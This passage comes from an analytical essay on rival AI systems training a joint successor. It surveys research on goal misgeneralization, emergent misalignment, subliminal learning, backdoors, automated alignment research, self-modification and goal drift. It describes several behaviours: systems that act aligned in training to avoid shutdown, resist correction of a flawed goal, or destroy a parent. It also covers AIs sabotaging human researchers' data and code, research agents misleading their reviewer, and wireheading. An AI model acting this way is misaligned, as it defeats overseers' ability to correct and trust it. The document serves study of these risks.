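| B's goal only | 97% | 30% | 0% |
| Both goals, with a coin toss in each conflict | 97.5% | 15% | 10% |

A successor that tosses a coin in every conflict between A and B spreads its errors over both, but it agrees with the compromise less often in training than one that ignores B. If A and B pick the candidate that agrees most often, they will prefer the one that ignores B.

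The compromise favours B in those 20 episodes only because the stakes vary. If the stakes were equal, it would favour A in all 50, just as it gave A all the matter under linear utilities, so training on the compromise would be no different from training on A's goal.

### Why one parent's goal may win

Perfect training would close even a gap of two percentage points. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training that stops slightly short of perfection. They call a situation "distinguishing" if a system can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C under the true goal. Let α be the share of such situations in training and β their share after deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training ends within ε of the best achievable average return. They prove that if α is no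 larger than ε, training can end with a policy that, after deployment, is perfect for the substitute goal but falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

A system that ignores the true goal in a fraction α of situations loses at most α of the score, so training that tolerates a loss of that size can accept a substitute goal. If the substitute is A's goal, only the 20 episodes in the example that should be decided in B's favour distinguish it from the true goal, since A's goal gives the right answer in the other 30 conflicts. That makes α 2% and β 20%. The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not which goal the training will find.

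Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a substitute when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having many descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love. The agent probably learned to pursue keys over chests partly because it came across keys more often than it managed to open a chest.

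Both tendencies can work against a compromise. To follow the compromise, the successor has to recognise both paperclips and thumbtacks, estimate what each parent has at stake, and compare those stakes using the right weights, whereas following A's goal only requires it to care about paperclips. If the successor is scored for each paperclip within a minute, but for thumbtacks only when a monthly shipment goes out, it gets feedback on paperclips far more often, even though the score treats both parents exactly as they agreed. If the delays were reversed, it might learn B's goal despite that goal's lower weight.

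The rivals may not be able to predict the successor's bias by working out which goal is simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Shape and colour had predicted the reward equally well in training, and the researchers had done nothing to favour colour.

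In experiments, the number of distinguishing cases needed has varied with the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to act as mice looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training kept producing agents that sought the corner instead of the cheese, until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 20 episodes in the example therefore fall in a range where the outcome depends on the details of the task.

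### A goal that neither parent holds

The successor might also learn a third goal, like the one that led to the staples. For example, it might value anything made of bent wire at 0.6 and anything with a sharp point at 0.4. It would then value paperclips for the wire and thumbtacks for the point, and it would get all 1,000 episodes right, including the 50 conflicts. But a staple is bent wire with two sharp points, so the successor would prefer staples to both once it could make them.

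This is a separate danger because conflicts between A and B don't expose it. Such a successor uses the agreed weights but applies them to the wrong things, so a parent that watches only for favouritism would find none.

The older experiments suggest less artificial examples. Steel is useful for making both paperclips and thumbtacks, as keys were for opening chests, so a successor trained while steel was scarce might keep hoarding it when it was plentiful. If the parents instead taught it by demonstrating how they would settle disputes, it might learn to copy whoever is demonstrating, like the agent that followed its partner around the spheres. After both parents had shut down, it would have nobody to copy, or it might copy an outsider that behaved like them.

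### Training on more conflicts

An obvious remedy is to include many more conflicts in training. If 500 of the 1,000 episodes involved conflict, in the same proportions as before, a successor with only A's goal would agree with the compromise in 80% of all episodes instead of 98%, and the difference would be hard to miss in training. There is good evidence for this approach. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins everywhere. Their shield collectors behaved well after training on episodes long enough for the monsters to disappear. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area that could contain the cheese, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

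Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that searches for situations in which the system does badly, so the parents don't have to think of every conflict themselves. They measure how badly the system does by its regret, which is the best return any policy could get in a situation minus the return the system gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed set of situations, whereas minimax-regret training minimises regret on the worst mixture of situations the adversary can find. If the system ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving it out of the corner until the system stops ignoring it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of situations the adversary could have chosen.

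In the experiments, programs that kept and replayed high-regret levels came closer to this ideal than ordinary training did. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these programs worked if 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The best one worked at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible return for each level. When the same program had to estimate the best possible return from experience in the game of keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training. A and B would also have to estimate, because they cannot calculate the best possible use of a galaxy.

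Rivals may have an advantage here that Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not discuss, because each has a strong reason to look for flaws in the successor's goal. A would want to find situations in which the successor neglects paperclips, B would want to find those in which it neglects thumbtacks, and both would lose if it preferred staples.

However, the guarantee covers only situations the adversary can produce, and it requires a reliable score in each of them. The second condition could be hard for a compromise to meet, because the unusual conflicts most important for training are also the ones A and B are least likely to have settled. For example, they may never have discussed whether a simulated paperclip counts. If they guess at a score, they risk misspecification, and if they leave the case out, the successor's behaviour will depend on how it generalises from other cases.

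Shah and colleagues stress how hard it is to anticipate everything that might change after training. Some features of the world stay the same throughout training, and nobody thinks to vary them. For a jointly built successor, one such feature is that A and B exist and can correct it in every real training episode. After the hand-over, they can no longer correct it. A and B could simulate their own absence during training, provided the successor can't tell the simulation from the real thing.

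A successor can also move outside its training conditions by becoming more capable. Shah and colleagues let an agent earn reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping helped it both to chop as fast as possible and to chop sustainably. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest, and it took a long time to learn to chop sustainably. Similarly, the conflict between staples and the compromise might appear only once the successor is skilled enough to make staples cheaply, which it never was in training.

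Training the successor on more conflicts would not help if it understood that it was in training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves exactly like the intended system during training, because it knows its makers would shut it down for acting on that goal. A successor like this could decide every conflict correctly until its parents had gone.

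### Learning from two rewards

Some of this work is directly relevant to training with more than one reward function. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) started with an agent that had seen coins only at the right-hand end of levels. They showed it 50 new levels without any reward, and their program identified two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. They then compared four agents on levels where the coin was placed at random.

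An agent that only moved right got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and one with standard training got it in 59.1%. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards got it in 65.4%. For the last agent, a person looked at two pictures, each showing success under one of the candidate rewards, and picked the correct one. That agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

Maximising the average of two rewards is a compromise that weights them equally, so this is a small example of training on a compromise. It led the agent to get the coin somewhat more often. But Armstrong and colleagues report only how often the agents got the coin, so their figures don't show whether the agent gave the two goals equal weight when they conflicted. They were also testing their own company's proprietary program on a single game.

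The choice between pictures might be more useful to A and B than the averaging. Before the hand-over, they could have the successor produce examples that distinguish between the goals it might have learned, then tell it which goal is correct. If the candidates are the compromise and a taste for staples, A and B will give the same answer. If the candidates are the compromise and A's goal, A gains by naming its own goal, so they would have to settle such questions by consulting the contract.

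Shah and colleagues suggest that a system already in use could keep every goal that fits its training and ask humans what to do whenever these goals conflict. A successor could not do this once its parents have shut down, because it would have nobody to ask.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

The problems described so far came from training on too few kinds of situation. Since 2025, researchers have also studied how training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of data) using examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

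The change depends partly on how the examples are presented. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the phenomenon with goal misgeneralization, as another way models generalise from training in unintended directions. The cases differ because insecure code is bad training material to begin with, whereas A and B score every episode correctly. In both, though, the training data do not specify how broadly the model should apply what it learns.

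Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They asked one of these two models to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone it had trusted. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would confront the person with a gun. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes.

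The form of the data may explain part of this disagreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to superficial features. A misaligned model's apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples depended largely on differences in response length. A and B could be similarly misled if they tried to correct a fault in the successor and it then passed their tests.

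Researchers disagree about why the lesson spreads. On one account, the model infers what kind of character would write such answers and adopts that character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence for this. Removing a persona-related part of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without any fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Li and colleagues think the explanation is more ordinary, and that harmful answers spread to questions similar to the training data. They found that the closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model that they only prompted to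 act as an evil character showed no such pattern.

If Li and colleagues are right, A and B could predict which of the successor's decisions a late correction would disturb, and test those first. That would help if they needed to fix how the successor handles one kind of dispute shortly before the hand-over. But the prediction is statistical and based on language models answering questions, not on systems that run factories.

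Schreiber and Goldstein offer the simpler precaution of stopping training early. In their runs, models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before broad misalignment appeared. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that a model made safer this way will fit the training data less well, since different training schedules did not produce better-behaved models that fitted it equally well. Losing a few per cent of performance may be acceptable for insecure code, but it could be a serious problem for a compromise, because in the 1,000-episode example a successor that cares only about paperclips already agrees with the parents' contract 98% of the time.

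## Whether AI parents can align a successor better than humans can

A and B may understand machine learning far better than the researchers whose agents ran past the coin, and each can copy itself and inspect its own code. They might therefore be much better than humans at alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its builder wants. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the law professor Salib, argues that AIs would mostly face the same difficulties as humans. It concludes that an AI capable of building a stronger version of itself would usually prefer not to.

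### Bending and casting

Salib starts with the usual argument that humans should fear advanced AI. A highly capable system can have any goal, almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and protect itself, and alignment is hard. This argument doesn't depend on the builder being human, so he applies it to a paperclip AI that is considering building a stronger successor on its own.

Suppose an AI, A, was trained to make paperclips and is building a successor. A seems to have one advantage over human builders. They cannot write down exactly what they want, but A's training objective is code that A can copy into the successor. However, training objectives usually reward a system only for what it does itself, because a system credited for every paperclip made anywhere would learn little from its score. A successor with a copy of A's objective would therefore try to make the paperclips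 itself and treat A as a rival for steel. A could avoid this by having both systems share a single running copy of the objective, so that whatever counts for one counts for the other.

Even then, A may not care about its training objective. Suppose A earned its rewards by bending wire into paperclips and came to value the bending, an example of goal misgeneralization. A then trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. It scores better than A on that objective, but from A's point of view it wastes metal that A could have bent. A would try to stop the successor, which would expect this and have good reason to destroy A first.

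A cannot copy its real goal into the successor instead, because that would require A to fully interpret its own network. Human researchers cannot fully interpret neural networks either.

Salib gives three reasons to expect capable agents to end up with goals that differ from their training objectives. First, an agent will probably find some other goal that earns reward before it finds the training objective, and later training builds on that goal. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Third, developers tend to discard systems that openly pursue the score itself.

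If he is right, A and B have a problem before training starts. A was rewarded for paperclips but may value bending wire, and B was rewarded for thumbtacks but may value stamping out flat discs. A contract that gives paperclips 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 would then describe neither parent's goal. Even if the training objective matched the contract and the successor learned that goal exactly, it might cast every paperclip instead of bending wire, leaving A with nothing it values.

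### When an AI would hold back

Salib thinks that whether AIs would refuse to improve themselves depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, recognising risk, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align the result | Moderate |
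| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognising risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| Recognising risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Alignment, recognising risk, self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, recognising risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

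He expects AIs to recognise the risk first, then learn to improve themselves, and only later learn to align the result. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. These abilities could arrive in a dangerous order only if alignment were easier than one of the other two, and he argues that humans would probably be safer too in that case.

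Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as humans, at least if the AIs have any say. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that frontier models already help develop their successors. This doesn't test Salib's prediction, because human developers assign the models that work.

Rival AIs will probably be able to build a joint successor before they can align it. A and B might therefore have to decide whether to merge before they can align the result, perhaps under pressure from competitors.

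Salib thinks AIs could also hold back together. They could show each other their code, an AI that met an exact copy of itself could infer the copy's plans, and few AIs would need to coordinate at first. They might also slow down human researchers by spoiling their data or adding bugs to their programs. But A and B are not copies of each other, and Salib concedes that showing code only works if the other AI can understand the relevant parts of it. Rivals that could read each other's networks that well would have solved much of the problem of aligning a successor, so they would have less reason to hold back.

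Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* is the only earlier academic paper Salib found that formally examines whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves. According to Salib, Gans's economic models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in accumulating power, and that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem. Both assumptions are debatable, according to Salib and a review of AI safety papers in 2017. The first assumption does not fit a merger, because a jointly built successor has to be general enough to take over everything its parents do.

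### Replies to Salib

Salib posted a shorter version of the paper online, and several readers objected that an AI can improve without becoming a new mind. It can run on better processors, learn more about the world, or train narrow AIs as tools. One reader compared this to adding a calculator to one's brain. Salib agreed that such changes carry less risk but thought they were also less likely to transform what an AI can do. In the paper he adds that even a large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities, and that many copies of an AI working together might behave in ways that no single copy intends, as happens in corporations. Anthropic found some evidence for the point about copies when teams of AI agents with a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

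This objection may work against Salib, but it doesn't help A and B much. Faster processors wouldn't change A's goal, and a compromise requires a system with a goal that neither parent had, whether the parents build that system from scratch or rewrite themselves.

The suggestion that an AI could experiment on copies of itself is more useful to A and B. The AI could change a copy a little at a time, test each version, and delete any that went wrong. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change back, so the original would have to detect the shift just before it happened. This problem is less serious for A and B than for an AI that modifies itself, because they keep running while they build the successor and can delete failed drafts until the hand-over.

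Copies could also help a parent that cannot read its own goal. A could show a copy of itself thousands of possible outcomes and record which ones it prefers. If A values bending wire, the copy should reject a pile of cast paperclips, even if A has always described itself as a paperclip maker. A and B could then correct the contract before training the successor on it. This only works for outcomes that somebody thinks to show, and the successor could still learn a different goal from the corrected score.

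Dai also thought that AIs with simpler values, such as paperclip maximizers, would find it easier to acquire an explicit utility function and to build successors jointly. A reader of Salib's argument similarly expected that a paperclip AI would improve itself with confidence, while an AI with human values would have to be more careful. Another reader doubted that a goal with 1,000 requirements would be much harder to pass on than one with 100, since the main difficulty is passing on any goal reliably.

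Salib also warns that an AI's learned goals would probably look less coherent than "bend metal", so an AI with a simple training objective may not have simple values. Even if both parents have simple goals, their compromise is not simple, because the successor also has to compare what each parent has at stake. Dai's point may matter most when one parent's goal is much simpler than the other's. If A wants paperclips and B wants something as complicated as human flourishing, they can test A's part of the compromise much more thoroughly than B's, so B bears more of the risk that training goes wrong.

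### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Salib assumes that a parent AI must be able to read a goal before it can bind a successor to that goal. Experiments with language models suggest that some traits can pass from one model to another without anyone reading them.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, from Cloud and colleagues (2025). Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction or any text about owls. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

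Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by the two models' shared starting parameters. Under certain conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with owls. The researchers found no transfer between models with independent starting parameters.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this explanation on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. It compared students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured an animal with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did and, among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming it.

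| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning does not require teacher and student to share starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. But the effect is much weaker when these differ, and other tests have not detected it at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction, for any of the three animals tested. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student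 that started from the same model better at counting letters, but a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Preferences pass between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened even after researchers removed every answer that an AI judge connected with the preference. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading it. This makes the transfer easier to catch than transfer through numbers.

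If the successor starts as a copy of A, and both parents then write training data for it, it could absorb A's unstated preferences far more readily than B's. Even if A wrote its half of the data in good faith, it could still pull the successor toward bending wire. This partly answers Salib from A's side, because A would be passing on a preference it cannot read. But it also shifts the compromise against B, through data that look harmless and in a way the contract doesn't cover.

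*Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, can also pass through unrelated data. A dishonest parent could therefore use the same route for sabotage.

B should therefore insist that the successor start from new parameters that neither parent has used. Even then, the successor could learn more from A than from B. Tang and colleagues found that some models are good teachers but poor students, and that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

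Limiting how much the data can change the successor, as a precaution, could make it more likely to pick up a parent's unwanted traits. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its parameters freely, and 87% of the time when they restricted training to a very small kind of adjustment. More data from the same teacher also strengthened the effect.

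These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and Tang and colleagues used models with only 160 million parameters in most of their tests. Nobody has shown that a model can pass on a complicated goal this way, even in part. The student in *Beyond Owls* stayed far below its teacher's accuracy of 97.6%. A parent that relied on subliminal learning could not control which of its traits its successor learned, so it might pass on its faults along with its goals.

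### AI systems as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether AIs are good at aligning other AIs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, set teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions and were not allowed to train the model to imitate a stronger one.

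The agents improved the model's behaviour on all ten problems, including on tests they had not optimised for. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Training against a single test did not generalise this way, which fits the earlier evidence that a system needs varied training situations.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours working on seven of the problems and submitted 30 ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

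In one experiment that comes closer to an AI parent preparing its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

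Other work from 2026 suggests the same. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes other models to remove safety failures with little human help. Anthropic also had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reports that the agents did better than human researchers. A and B would be in the weaker model's position, since they want a successor more capable than themselves.

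This is good evidence against the idea that AIs would find alignment just as hard as humans do, at least when they can measure failure. The agents could try far more ideas than a person, at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each human researcher. But humans had decided what counted as a failure and built the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to check its ideas against if nobody has written a test for the problem. A and B would not have written a test for staples unless they had already thought of staples.

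The study has other limits that matter for a hand-over. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. In the trial with Opus 4.8, that model was only slightly stronger than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 compared with 156 on a general index of capability. A much larger gap could make the successor's behaviour harder to judge. The selected methods also made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and the checks for lost skills would probably have missed any drop of less than about 11 points.

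Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent only retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. However, these agents had much less reason to cheat than A and B, who are negotiating over a galaxy.

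### What a second parent adds

An AI that builds a successor alone has to find out what it wants and train the successor to want the same things. A and B each have to find out what they want too, but they also have to tell each other, and neither can check what the other says by reading its network.

Some mistakes in these reports mainly hurt the parent that makes them. If B asks for thumbtacks when it values flat discs, B gets the wrong product, and A still gets its paperclips. A mistake about how much B cares is a bigger risk to A. Suppose the successor can use a moon for either parent, and the moon is worth 0.10 to each of them on their common scale. If A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, the weighted values are 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, so the successor gives the moon to A. If B mistakenly reports that the moon is worth 0.20 to it, B's weighted value rises to 0.08, and B gets the moon.

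The common scale limits this kind of exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. Each parent's total is fixed, so if B claims an extra 0.10 for the moon, it has to claim 0.10 less for something else. But B can take that 0.10 from matter that A values so highly that B would have lost it anyway. B might also exaggerate without knowing it, because an AI that cannot read its own goals can be mistaken about how much it values a moon. A would have no easy way to tell this error from a lie.

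Each parent could let the other question copies of it under controlled conditions, so that each could at least observe the other's choices instead of relying on reports. But a copy that recognises the test could choose whatever helps its side in the negotiations. Even a developer with full access to its own models can miss a serious problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment. A would have to audit B, a rival that runs on a different kind of network, with only the access B was willing to give.

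## How the successor's goals can change after the hand-over

Suppose the audits go well, and A and B hand everything to a successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4, exactly as they agreed. As it runs the galaxy, the successor will learn things A and B never knew and replace its own code many times, and any of this could change its goals. The main reason to expect its goals to survive is that the successor would want to keep them.

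### Why an agent would protect its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect more of them if its future self also wants paperclips, so it will reject a change to that goal. It judges the change by its present goals, even though it would be content with the new ones afterwards.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, an agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function, or the rule for picking actions, that it will use at the next step. Its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it values the future at

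V = E[u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …],

where E stands for the expected value and γ is the agent's discount factor. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

The formula doesn't specify whether the agent scores a later step by the goals it has now or by the goals it will have then. It also doesn't specify whether the agent accounts for the effect of the change when it predicts its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

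| Agent | Scores the future by | Allows for changes in its own later actions | Attitude to changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Makes no difference | Seeks changes |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

In the earlier example with square-root utilities, the successor makes about 69% of the matter into paperclips and scores about 0.72. If it dropped thumbtacks from its goals, it would make only paperclips. A hedonistic successor makes this change because it judges the resulting future by its new goals, under which that future is worth 1. A realistic successor refuses because the same future is worth only 0.6 under its present goals. An ignorant successor expects to keep dividing the matter as before, so it sees no loss in the change and might make it by accident.

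A hedonistic agent can do even better by adopting a goal that any situation satisfies completely. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses the bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The program then has no incentive to play good chess, and may act only to survive and keep receiving that score.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by its original utility function. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, as long as it expects to do no worse by its original goals. The result also allows the weights to shift if the parents wrote those shifts into a consistent plan, since the shifts are then part of the goal. It does not cover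 tampering with the inputs, so a chess program might still alter the game to report wins that never happened.

According to the theorem, the agent protects whatever goal it starts with. If training left the successor wanting staples, it will defend that goal as firmly as it would have defended the intended one. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. A successor that is better at preventing value drift is therefore harder to correct if its goal has misgeneralized.

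### When the agent makes small mistakes

A realistic agent in this model never makes a poor choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but gave the agent small flaws. It might make slightly suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world, or use the wrong discount factor. They worked out the most value the agent could lose from each flaw.

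If the agent's choices are imperfect by up to ε, the possible loss at step t is

ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The loss can grow exponentially because of discounting. A loss of that size at step t is worth only ε at step 1, so an agent that overlooks differences of ε can accept a change that does the damage much later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most the future can be worth is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and everything by step 67. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 could take about 920 steps to lose everything, and an impatient one with γ = 0.5 only nine.

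The other three flaws do not get worse over time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with the same numbers, whether or not it can modify itself. It still chooses the best action according to that function, so it protects the function from further changes. A small error in the successor's goals at the hand-over might therefore stay small, but A and B could eventually lose everything if its judgment about rewriting itself is slightly weak.

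These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it. The second assumption may be too pessimistic for an AI under human supervision, but it fits fairly well for a successor whose parents have shut down.

### When the meaning of the goal changes

Everitt and colleagues define utility over the agent's history of actions and observations, so the function returns a number whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. But A and B care about paperclips and thumbtacks, which the successor has to identify in its own model of the world. If it replaces that model with a better one, it has to work out what "paperclip" and "thumbtack" refer to in the new one.

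The successor's present goals may not specify what counts as a thumbtack. Suppose that both parents have linear utilities, so the successor is making only paperclips, and that it begins to doubt whether a thumbtack has to be a certain size. If it decides that one half as large is still a whole thumbtack, it can make twice as many from the same matter. It then switches entirely to making thumbtacks for B, as in the earlier example where they took fewer resources to make. The successor has not changed the weights on its parents' utilities. Both readings of "thumbtack" fit its earlier goal, so it can sincerely claim to have kept that goal, though A would disagree. It could defer to the part of its network that recognised thumbtacks at the hand-over, but that part learned from ordinary factories and might classify unfamiliar objects arbitrarily.

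The theorem also has a problem with agents whose goals have no clear location. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which is mostly optimistic about preserving goals, points out that people seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AIs do the same, new experiences might occasionally shift their values without anyone choosing it. The successor might reject every proposal to change its goals and still change them while learning to run a steelworks, because the same parts of its network hold both its goals and its new skills. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it would be realistic about deliberate rewrites but ignorant of how learning changes its goals as a side effect.

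### Drift during a long task

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models keep to a goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put each of four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while the simulation pushed it towards another, such as profit. The pressure came from emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful competitors, none of which directly told the model to change its goal.

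The drift score measures how much less of the budget the model put into suitable stocks than it did in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Under pressure, models plainly told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models plainly told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the model emphatically that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced the drift significantly in every case.

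In a harder version, which is closer to the successor's situation, the model had to make profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch back to cutting emissions. The danger is that it comes to treat profit as its goal, like the agent that hoarded keys. Models drifted more when the profit-making phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which had a profit-making phase of 64 steps. Models were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

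To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. The models were apparently copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

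Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in recent models during 30 steps of pressure. But when the same models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. Some of the others identified the right goal but failed to pursue it. Most of the models recovered in a simpler simulation, where they only had to order a queue of hospital patients.

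In any successor that works through many versions of itself, later versions may inherit the faults of earlier ones. If one version neglects thumbtacks for a century, the next may start with the right goals but continue the neglect after reading a hundred years of records.

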